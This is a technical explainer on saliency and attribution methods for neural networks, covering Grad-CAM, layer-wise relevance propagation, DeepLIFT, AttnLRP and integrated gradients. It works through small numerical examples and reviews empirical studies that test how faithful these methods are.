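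HiResCAM applied to the input image is the same as gradient × input. Researchers later used the unpooled product inside language models too. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at each internal activation by the difference between that activation and its value in another run, so the other run's value replaces zero as the baseline.

### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 by 14 map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether it comes from the stripes or the ears. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through active ReLU units. The product keeps the fine texture from guided backpropagation in the region that Grad-CAM highlights. In the photograph of the cat and dog, it shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

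The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM is only as reliable as guided backpropagation. *Saliency Maps* reports that Grad-CAM passed a test of whether maps depend on the trained model, but Guided Grad-CAM failed it.

### The original studies

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They chose photographs with exactly two kinds of object, made maps for 90 image-class pairs, and asked 43 online workers which of the two objects each map showed. The workers were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but workers still misread almost 40% of its maps.

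In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable from −2 to 2, where a positive score meant VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone, so most of the preference for the better network was present without Grad-CAM.

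To localise objects, the researchers kept the cells above 15% of a map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They counted an answer as correct only if both the class and the box were right. The last column below divides the share of correct answers by the share of images classified correctly, to separate box quality from classifier accuracy.

| Method, on versions of VGG-16 | Localisation error | Classification error | Correct boxes when the class was right |
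|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 61.1% | 30.4% | 56% |
| CAM | 57.2% | 33.4% | 64% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 30.4% | 62% |

Both methods clearly beat the plain gradient. Grad-CAM has a small lead over CAM because it uses the original classifier, which lost accuracy when it was rebuilt for CAM. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compared CAM with five newer localisation methods under the same rules and found no major improvement over it.

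A map can locate an object accurately without showing what the network used, since a classifier may recognise a train by its tracks. Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM matched the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM, even on networks for which HiResCAM is provably exact. Workers who compared the two usually judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger and rounder. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients seems to spread the highlight over more of the object than the network used.

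Selvaraju and colleagues also compared their maps with the effects of occluding parts of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions. Grad-CAM matched the measured effects better than guided backpropagation did, but still only weakly.

The most practical result in the Grad-CAM paper concerns a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. The researchers needed the maps only to form a hypothesis, which they could then check against the data.

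### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers repeatedly mix information between tokens, and in the standard design, the class scores come from one extra token that belongs to no patch. A vision transformer has no feature maps in the original sense, so anyone applying Grad-CAM has to choose which internal values to use instead.

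*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts well over 100 plausible ways to apply Grad-CAM to a single standard vision transformer. In its examples, some of the resulting maps highlight the object, while others highlight almost everything except the object. Of the 175 papers it examined that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on vision transformers, 58% referred only to methods for convolutional networks. Readers of such papers often can't tell which of the possible maps they are seeing.

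*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a deletion test, which removes patches in order of attribution and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. Lower scores are better. On a small vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random order at 0.480, while attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored 0.221. The Grad-CAM maps came from the last layer, where Wall and colleagues found that maps can be nearly blank because the patch tokens no longer feed into the class score. The choice of layer may not fully explain the poor score, since Grad-CAM also scored between 0.495 and 0.525 on the study's convolutional networks.

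Grad-CAM did much better in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), which tested it on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. It tied for the best of seven methods with a deletion score of 0.336, compared with 0.417 for HiResCAM and 0.512 for a random order. HiResCAM's lower rank does not contradict its proof, which does not extend to transformers. These scores come from a test that blocked the model's attention to the removed patches. When the researchers painted the patches black instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, almost the same as the 0.355 for a random order. The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and the ranking may differ for a more accurate model.

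### Medical images

Grad-CAM locates disease much better in some tasks than in others. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the brightest point of the map fell on the marked lesion in 91% of cases. For pituitary tumours, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports less than 13%, although the classifier was right more than 94% of the time. That classifier may have used evidence outside the tumour, or the maps may have shown the evidence in the wrong place. On prostate tissue, *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) found that gradient-based CAM methods, including HiResCAM, agreed with pathologists' markings better than the other methods tested.

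In the lung study, three radiologists also read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but some of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a larger test on chest X-rays from the training hospital and two external sites. On 520 findings from one external site, the brightest point fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network (a DenseNet) and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical for the DenseNet, so Grad-CAM's averaging can't explain its misses.

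They also tested whether the maps could be used to detect individual wrong diagnoses. For each map, they measured how strongly the attribution was concentrated in the chest. The convolutional network's maps were about as concentrated there for false alarms as for correct findings, presumably because the misleading evidence was in the chest too. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence did not meaningfully improve detection at any site. At the Vietnamese site, 57% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%.

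## How does layer-wise relevance propagation share out a prediction?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a fixed total and divides it among the inputs, working back from the output one layer at a time. Each unit splits its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, according to how much each contributed. The relevance that reaches a pixel is that pixel's attribution. LRP continues all the way to the input, whereas Grad-CAM stops at a late layer. It takes about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

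### Conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer. Unit i then contributes zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ to the weighted sum in unit k. If unit k has relevance Rₖ, the part that goes back to unit i is

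Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × zᵢₖ / (z₁ₖ + z₂ₖ + …)

The relevance of unit i is the total of these parts over all the units it feeds into.

The fractions for each unit k add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and equals the class score. At the input layer, this conservation property amounts to completeness with a baseline whose score is zero.

Conservation alone does not determine the attributions. At the input (2, 1), the unit h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) from the small network in the first section has relevance 3, and its inputs contribute 4 and −1. Splitting the relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of these contributions gives 2.4 to x₁ and 0.6 to x₂. These add up to 3, but x₂ gets a positive attribution even though it lowers the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar split to show that a rule can satisfy conservation and still be unrealistic. They define LRP as a set of constraints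 that many rules can meet.

### The 0-, ε- and γ-rules

Samek, Arras and colleagues list seven rules in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. The three below are among the most common. Here zᵢ is the contribution of input i to one unit, z is the sum of all contributions, and zᵢ⁺ is zᵢ if positive and zero otherwise. The formulas assume non-negative activations, such as those after a ReLU.

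| Rule | Fraction of the relevance that input i gets | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | zᵢ / z | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | zᵢ / (z + ε) | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / (sum of the same over all inputs) | 24/7 ≈ 3.43 | −3/7 ≈ −0.43 | 3 |

The 0-rule, the formula from the previous subsection, becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 4 and −3.9, they sum to 0.1, and the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 40 and −39.

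The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number, with the same sign as z, to the denominator. With ε = 1, the same unit passes back about 3.6 and −3.5, and the remaining 0.9 of the relevance is lost, so conservation holds only approximately. A unit with a large sum loses proportionally less, so the rule mainly reduces the relevance passed back by units whose inputs are weak or largely cancel out. The size of the reduction depends on ε. The Julia-XAI documentation's *LRP Rule Overview* gives a default of 0.000001, which would produce almost the same result as the 0-rule in the table's example.

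The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions and conserves relevance. For the contributions 4 and −3.9, γ = 1 gives attributions of about 1.95 and −0.95. As γ grows, the negative attributions shrink towards zero. The limit is called the z⁺-rule, which counts only positive contributions. For the unit in the table, the z⁺-rule gives 3 to x₁ and nothing to x₂.

Practitioners usually use different rules for different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the 0-rule only for the very top layers, the ε-rule for fully connected layers, and the γ-rule or a similar rule for convolutional layers, where it is hard to separate the positive and negative effects of single pixels. In their example, such a mixture highlights the head and comb of a rooster. Practitioners developed this approach by looking at heatmaps. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019)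 was the first study to measure its effect. It used object detection, and its results supported choosing the rule by layer.

### Why the 0-rule is gradient × input

In a ReLU network without bias terms, the 0-rule gives exactly the same attributions as gradient × input. The proof goes backwards from the output. Suppose that every unit k in some layer has relevance

Rₖ = aₖ × ∂S/∂aₖ

This is true at the output, where the activation is S and its derivative with respect to itself is 1. If unit k is on, its activation aₖ equals the sum of its contributions, so the aₖ in the relevance cancels the denominator of the 0-rule. Unit i gets aᵢwᵢₖ × ∂S/∂aₖ from it. If unit k is off, it has no relevance to pass on. Adding up over k gives

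Rᵢ = aᵢ × (sum over active units k of wᵢₖ × ∂S/∂aₖ) = aᵢ × ∂S/∂aᵢ

by the chain rule. The same relation therefore holds one layer further down, and eventually at the input. In the small network, the score of 9 moves entirely to unit A, which splits it into 12 and −3. These are the gradient × input values from the first section.

If a layer has bias terms, the equality still holds as long as the denominator includes the bias, but some of the relevance then goes to the bias. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the 0-rule gives 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias. These add up to the correct output of 0.1, but the attribution to x is as misleading as before.

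The other rules also multiply the input by a gradient, but they modify the factors used to compute it in the backward pass. The ε-rule replaces the slope of an active ReLU, which is 1, with z/(z + ε). In the table's example this is ¾, so the modified gradient is (1.5, −0.75) and the products are 3 and −0.75. The γ-rule increases the positive weights and then rescales the result. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP in a single backward pass by multiplying the input by a gradient with modified local derivatives.

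### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) offers a theoretical reason to prefer one modified gradient to another. Its method uses a separate first-order expansion for each neuron, because a single expansion of a whole deep network is unreliable. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below, chooses a baseline (called a root point) where that function is zero or small, and attributes the difference from that baseline to the neuron's inputs.

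For the unit h, the attribution of each input is its weight times its distance from the root point. Different root points lead to different rules:

| Rule | Root point | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | 3 | −0.75 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (2/7, 4/7) | 24/7 | −3/7 |
| z⁺-rule | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| w²-rule | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The z⁺-rule, for instance, keeps x₂ fixed and lowers x₁ until the unit reaches zero. At the root point of the ε-rule, the unit still has the value 0.75, which is the relevance the rule loses. The w²-rule uses the nearest point where the unit is zero, and is meant for input layers whose values can be any real number.

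Samek and colleagues regard this as a strength of LRP, since one can derive a rule for a particular kind of layer from the values its inputs can take. To extend the argument to many layers, they assume that a unit's relevance is its activation times a roughly constant factor. They argue that the factor is roughly constant because it depends on the activations only through sums over many units, which dilute each unit's effect.

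In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) dispute the theory. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if no unit switches on or off between the input and the root point. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which this holds. They also tested the common rules on 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network. With γ = 1, the gradient at the root point matched the gradient at the input in only 38.7% of cases. An untrained network is enough for a counterexample, though the percentage may differ in trained ones.

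Their other objection concerns the choice of root points. If the root points stay fixed under small changes to the layer's input, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from a baseline. If they move with the input, their movement enters the formula, and a suitable choice of root points can justify any attribution. There is a hint of this problem in the table, where the w²-rule has a valid root point but produces the same 2.4 and 0.6 as the split by absolute size, which gave x₂ the wrong sign.

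These arguments show that the theory can't justify LRP's attributions, though the attributions may still be good. Evidence for a rule therefore has to come from tests.

### Maps that ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a more practical problem in *When Explanations Lie*. Under the z⁺-rule, every unit passes on only positive fractions of its relevance. Over many layers, this mixes the relevance and erases the information about where it started.

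Suppose each layer has two units. The left unit sends 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right one, while the right unit sends 40% to the left and 60% to the right. After one step, the left unit has 70% of the relevance if it all started on the left, and 40% if it all started on the right. After five steps, the figures are 57.2% and 57.0%, so a map at that depth would look almost the same whichever unit it was supposed to explain.

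Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices behave like this under fairly general conditions. The product converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the overall scale of the map, and normalising the map for display removes that scale. This doesn't happen with the 0-rule because its fractions can be negative, as with the 4/3 and −1/3 for the unit h.

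They checked this on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. For the affected methods, the map for a randomly chosen class was almost identical to the map for the correct one. In one picture, the z⁺-rule gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They also started the backward pass from random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means the same direction. It reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backward rules. The exceptions were the 0-rule and DeepLIFT, and one setting of a related LRP rule converged less strongly on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also gave maps that hardly depended on the later layers, but in their case because they discard negative signals in the backward pass.

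One response is to use the 0-rule in the fully connected layers and a z⁺-type rule only in the convolutional ones. This makes the maps depend on the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16 the upper layers could only brighten or darken coarse regions of the map, without changing the details inside them. On ResNet-50, mixing the rules did not prevent the convergence.

Arras, Osman and Samek replied in 2022 by testing a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The z⁺-rule highlighted the objects that each question was about, so they suggested that the problem might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 maps. Changing the question changed the map, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question left the map visually unchanged, so the maps did not show why the network preferred one answer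 to another. They attributed the rule's success at highlighting the right objects to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for the inputs. That would explain why they look sensible, but it would also mean that they do not share out a prediction, which was the purpose of LRP. This may not matter for some uses. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough to locate the evidence and few scans contain evidence for conflicting diagnoses.

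### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, resembles LRP but passes back differences from a baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much every activation differs. At each nonlinear unit, its simpler rule, called Rescale, replaces the gradient with

(change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

This is the slope of the straight line between the two points, so it can be positive where the gradient is zero. For example, the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is saturated at (1, 1), where the 0-rule assigns zero relevance to both inputs and the whole score to a bias. With the baseline (0, 0), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the slope is ½. x₁ and x₂ each lower the ReLU's input by 1, so each gets an attribution of ½, and the two add up to the full output difference of 1.

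DeepLIFT always satisfies completeness for the chosen baseline and needs only one backward pass. Another version, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately at each nonlinearity, which can reveal effects that cancel in the sum. Sixt and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's good result in their tests to the interaction between positive and negative relevance in its linear layers. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

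The drawback is that the user must choose a baseline. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls this choice the only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinearities. A related method, DeepSHAP, averages the results over many baselines.

### Rules for transformers

The original rules suit layers that compute weighted sums, but transformers also multiply and divide quantities that the network itself computes. For example, an attention head's output for a token is a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token it can attend to. The head computes the weights by comparing two other vectors, a query and a key, and turning the scores into positive weights with a softmax. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and normalisation layers as the main reasons gradient × input is unreliable in these models.

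Normalisation divides a token's list of numbers by a measure of their overall size. Doubling the list leaves the result almost unchanged, so the gradient × input values across the list add up to almost zero and nearly all the relevance is lost. Holding the divisor constant in the backward pass fixes this by letting the relevance pass straight through the division.

An activation function such as GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has one input and one output, so all of the output's relevance goes to that input, whatever the function's slope.

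Layer-wise relevance propagation needs another rule for products. In many language models, a gate multiplies the activations inside the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. If the gate is 0.5 and the value is 4, the output is 2. Gradient × input assigns 2 to each factor, for a total of 4. Halving each share to 1 restores conservation, because the total then equals the output.

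The simplest way to handle attention is to hold the attention weights constant, so that relevance flows only through the values. *XAI for Transformers* takes this approach, which is often called CP-LRP. It shows which tokens supplied the information, but it gives no relevance to the queries and keys that determined where the head attended. Relevance patching, which estimates the effect of replacing internal activations, uses transformer rules of this kind instead of the plain gradient.

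Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extend LRP to the queries and keys in *AttnLRP*. They halve the relevance between attention weights and values, then pass the weights' half back through the softmax. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ the resulting weight and rᵢ that weight's relevance, the score gets

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (rᵢ − sᵢ × (r₁ + r₂ + …))

A softmax turns scores of 2 and 0 into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The rule does not pass on the other 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that part of a softmax's output behaves like a bias, because its weights are positive even when all its scores are zero. Earlier rules that forced the total relevance to stay the same could assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step back would then divide by that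 zero. On a text about Mount Everest, two such rules produced relevances of up to 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's reached at most about 4.

### How AttnLRP performed

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by running a deletion test twice. They replaced the most relevant parts of the input first in one run and the least relevant first in the other. Each method's score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so higher is better. For question answering, they also checked how often the token with the highest attribution lay inside the correct answer.

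| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, top token in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −2.22 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 9.79 | 91% |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 96% |

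AttnLRP had the best result in every column, but not always because of how it treats attention. On the vision transformer, it used the γ-rule in some layers. CP-LRP's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when it used the γ-rule too, so the softmax rule explains very little of the improvement on that model. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in vision transformers if speed matters. The large gain over CP-LRP on Mixtral probably comes from that model's gates and its routing between specialised subnetworks, which involve further products and softmaxes. On Flan-T5-XL, which has a simpler design, AttnLRP led by only 94% to 91%.

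The question-answering test assumes that the model relies only on the answer's own words, which is not quite true. The deletion test's results depend on what replaces the removed tokens. Even so, gradient × input did so badly on Llama that the modified rules clearly capture something the plain gradient misses.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to every internal neuron. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to Phi-1.5, a small language model, which completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons was active mainly on texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model continued with a candy store instead. This shows that changing the two neurons together can change the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the cold neuron contributed on its own.

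### Later work on language models

Researchers had applied LRP inside transformers before AttnLRP. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass at the attention heads of a translation model to see which heads mattered most. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward layers. Results labelled "LRP" in different papers may therefore come from quite different calculations.

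The rules for products remain open to dispute. If a rule splits relevance equally between two factors, writing the product abc as (ab)c gives half the relevance to c, while writing it as a(bc) gives half to a, even though the network computes the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines a related concern, the disagreement between LRP and the effect of removing one part of the input at a time.

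Transformers need a separate signal, the positional encoding, to represent each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* points out another gap in earlier versions of LRP, which assigned no relevance to this signal. This omission breaks conservation and hides any effect of position on the prediction.

LRP has also been laborious to apply because someone has to write rules for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the basic operations in the graph that automatic differentiation software already builds. Its program, DynamicLRP, works backwards through that graph and normally passes on an operation's relevance only after all of it has arrived.

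## What do integrated gradients add, and how far do their axioms justify them?

Integrated gradients (IG) average the gradient over many points between a baseline and the input, then multiply that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the method because it gives credit to inputs whose gradient has fallen to zero through saturation, and because it needs no special backward rules like those of LRP and DeepLIFT. They also argued that IG is the only method that satisfies a short list of axioms, or desirable properties. Later papers found gaps in this argument and repaired most of them, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

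### Averaging the gradient along a line

Let x be the input, x′ the baseline and S the class score. The straight path between them consists of the points x′ + t(x − x′), where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, these points are copies of the image that start out black and gradually brighten. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

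The integral is the average of the partial derivative over the path. Gradient × input has the same form but uses only the derivative at t = 1. The course notes *Saliency Maps* omit the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The averages then measure the score's sensitivity along the path but generally don't add up to the change in score.

The saturated function from the earlier sections shows what the averaging does:

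y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) is (t, t), so the ReLU's input is 1 − 2t. Both derivatives are 1 in the first half of the path, where the ReLU is on, and 0 in the second half, where it is off, so each averages 0.5. Each input changes by 1 along the path, so each gets an attribution of 0.5, whereas the plain gradient gave zero.

The extra points matter only if the gradient changes along the path. In the two-unit network from the first section, no unit switches on or off between (0, 0) and (2, 1), so the gradient is (6, −3) throughout and IG gives 12 and −3, the same as gradient × input. The two methods agree for every ReLU network without bias terms if the baseline is zero, because scaling the input scales the sum in every unit without changing its sign. They differ for the saturated function because of its constant 1.

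### Why the attributions add up

The proof of completeness takes a few lines. Let h(t) be the score at the point x′ + t(x − x′), so that h(0) = S(x′) and h(1) = S(x). As t grows, input i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

h′(t) = (x₁ − x′₁) ∂S/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ) ∂S/∂xₙ

Now integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0). Each term on the right becomes one of the attributions. Therefore

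IG₁ + … + IGₙ = S(x) − S(x′)

The proof of completeness requires derivatives to exist along the path, but ReLU networks have kinks where they don't. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed the kinks do no harm as long as they take up no volume in the space of inputs. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the path may run along a kink. For instance, the function max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose slope is bounded, provided the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path.

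Completeness allows attributions to be added up over groups of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In another network of this kind, several atoms with different neighbours had identical attributions. That observation led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs.

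### Computing the average

In practice, a sum over m steps replaces the integral:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, 2, …, m.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with S(x) − S(x′). If the difference, the completeness gap, is large, repeat with more steps.

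Each step takes as much computation as one plain gradient map. The results below are for the saturated function, using the usual convention that a ReLU's derivative is 0 at the kink.

| Steps | Attribution of each input | Sum | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.497 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The sums are too low because the formula includes the end of the path, where the gradient is zero, and leaves out the start. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step would give exactly 0.5 here with only ten steps.

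Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. So many steps may be needed partly because the score can rise within a short stretch of the path. In an example from O'Reilly's *Explainability for Image Data*, a classifier's confidence in "sulfur-crested cockatoo" passes 98% about 15% of the way from a black baseline to the image. The gradients are close to zero after 20%, so only about four of 20 evenly spaced steps fall before that point, where the score is changing.

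A small gap shows only that the sum is close to the integral. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) explained how BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews. Going from 50 to 250 steps cut the gap from 0.304 to 0.055, but the attributions did hardly any better in tests that removed the highest-ranked words. Completeness holds for every baseline, so the gap can't be used to detect a bad one either.

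### What each axiom excludes

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished faults in an attribution method from faults in the model or from the effects of the unnatural images such experiments create. They started with sensitivity and implementation invariance, then added other axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of what it excludes |
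|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only one input differs from the baseline and the score changes, that input gets a nonzero attribution | Plain gradient, guided backpropagation |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | DeepLIFT |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the score gets zero | Dividing the difference equally among all pixels |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions | Taking absolute values |
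| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference in score | Occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal attributions | Moving one input before the other |

DeepLIFT also gives 0.5 to each input of the saturated function, and in a single backward pass. The case for the extra passes of IG therefore rests largely on implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two networks:

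F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks F and G give the same output for every input. Their output is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs of F but 2 and −1 to those of G, because it replaces the slope at each ReLU and the two networks place their ReLUs differently. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, since it uses only the derivatives of the whole function. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different attributions for F and G, though its 0-rule can't do so when it equals gradient × input.

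This axiom suits someone who wants to know which inputs an output depends on, but it is less clearly right for studying how a particular network arrives at that output, since two networks may compute the same function in different ways.

### Do the axioms leave only one method?

One can integrate the gradient along any path from the baseline to the input, not just a straight one. The attribution of input i is then the part of the change in score that comes from changes in xᵢ along the path. All such path methods satisfy completeness, by the same proof as before, but they can divide the total differently. For the product x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight path gives ½ to each input. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂, because most of the increase in x₁ happens while x₂ is still small.

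Sundararajan and colleagues first use a theorem by Friedman, about how participants share a project's cost, to argue that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argue that the straight line is the only path that satisfies symmetry. The result is the Aumann–Shapley rule from economics, which charges each participant its demand times the average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero.

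Even if both steps were correct, IG would be unique only among methods that use a single path. Shapley values satisfy the same axioms but average over many paths, one for each possible order of switching the inputs from their baseline to their actual values. On each path, the inputs are switched one at a time, and each is credited with the change it causes. For min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values give ½ to each input because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They object more to the computation Shapley values require, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

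Using Friedman's theorem was a mistake. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem applies only when costs never fall as demand rises and cost shares are never negative. A class score can fall as a pixel brightens, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and allowing this also permits methods that the theorem had ruled out.

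If the path doubles back, a method can satisfy all four axioms and still give a negative attribution to an input even though raising that input never lowers the output. For the product x₁x₂, suppose the path first goes once around the unit square by raising x₁, raising x₂, lowering x₁ and lowering x₂, then follows the diagonal to (1, 1). The loop gives −1 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, and the diagonal adds ½ to each, for totals of −½ and 1½.

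Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such cases with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average over monotone paths, on which no input ever reverses direction. The proof covers smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks when the paths do not run along kinks.

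Paths that turn back do have a use inside a network, where a neuron's activation may rise and then fall as an image brightens. Conductance, an extension of IG to internal neurons, integrates along whatever path the activations take. Lundstrom and colleagues used it to rank the neurons of ResNet-152, an image classifier. In a convolutional layer, switching off the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while switching off the lowest-ranked first preserved it better than a random order did. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

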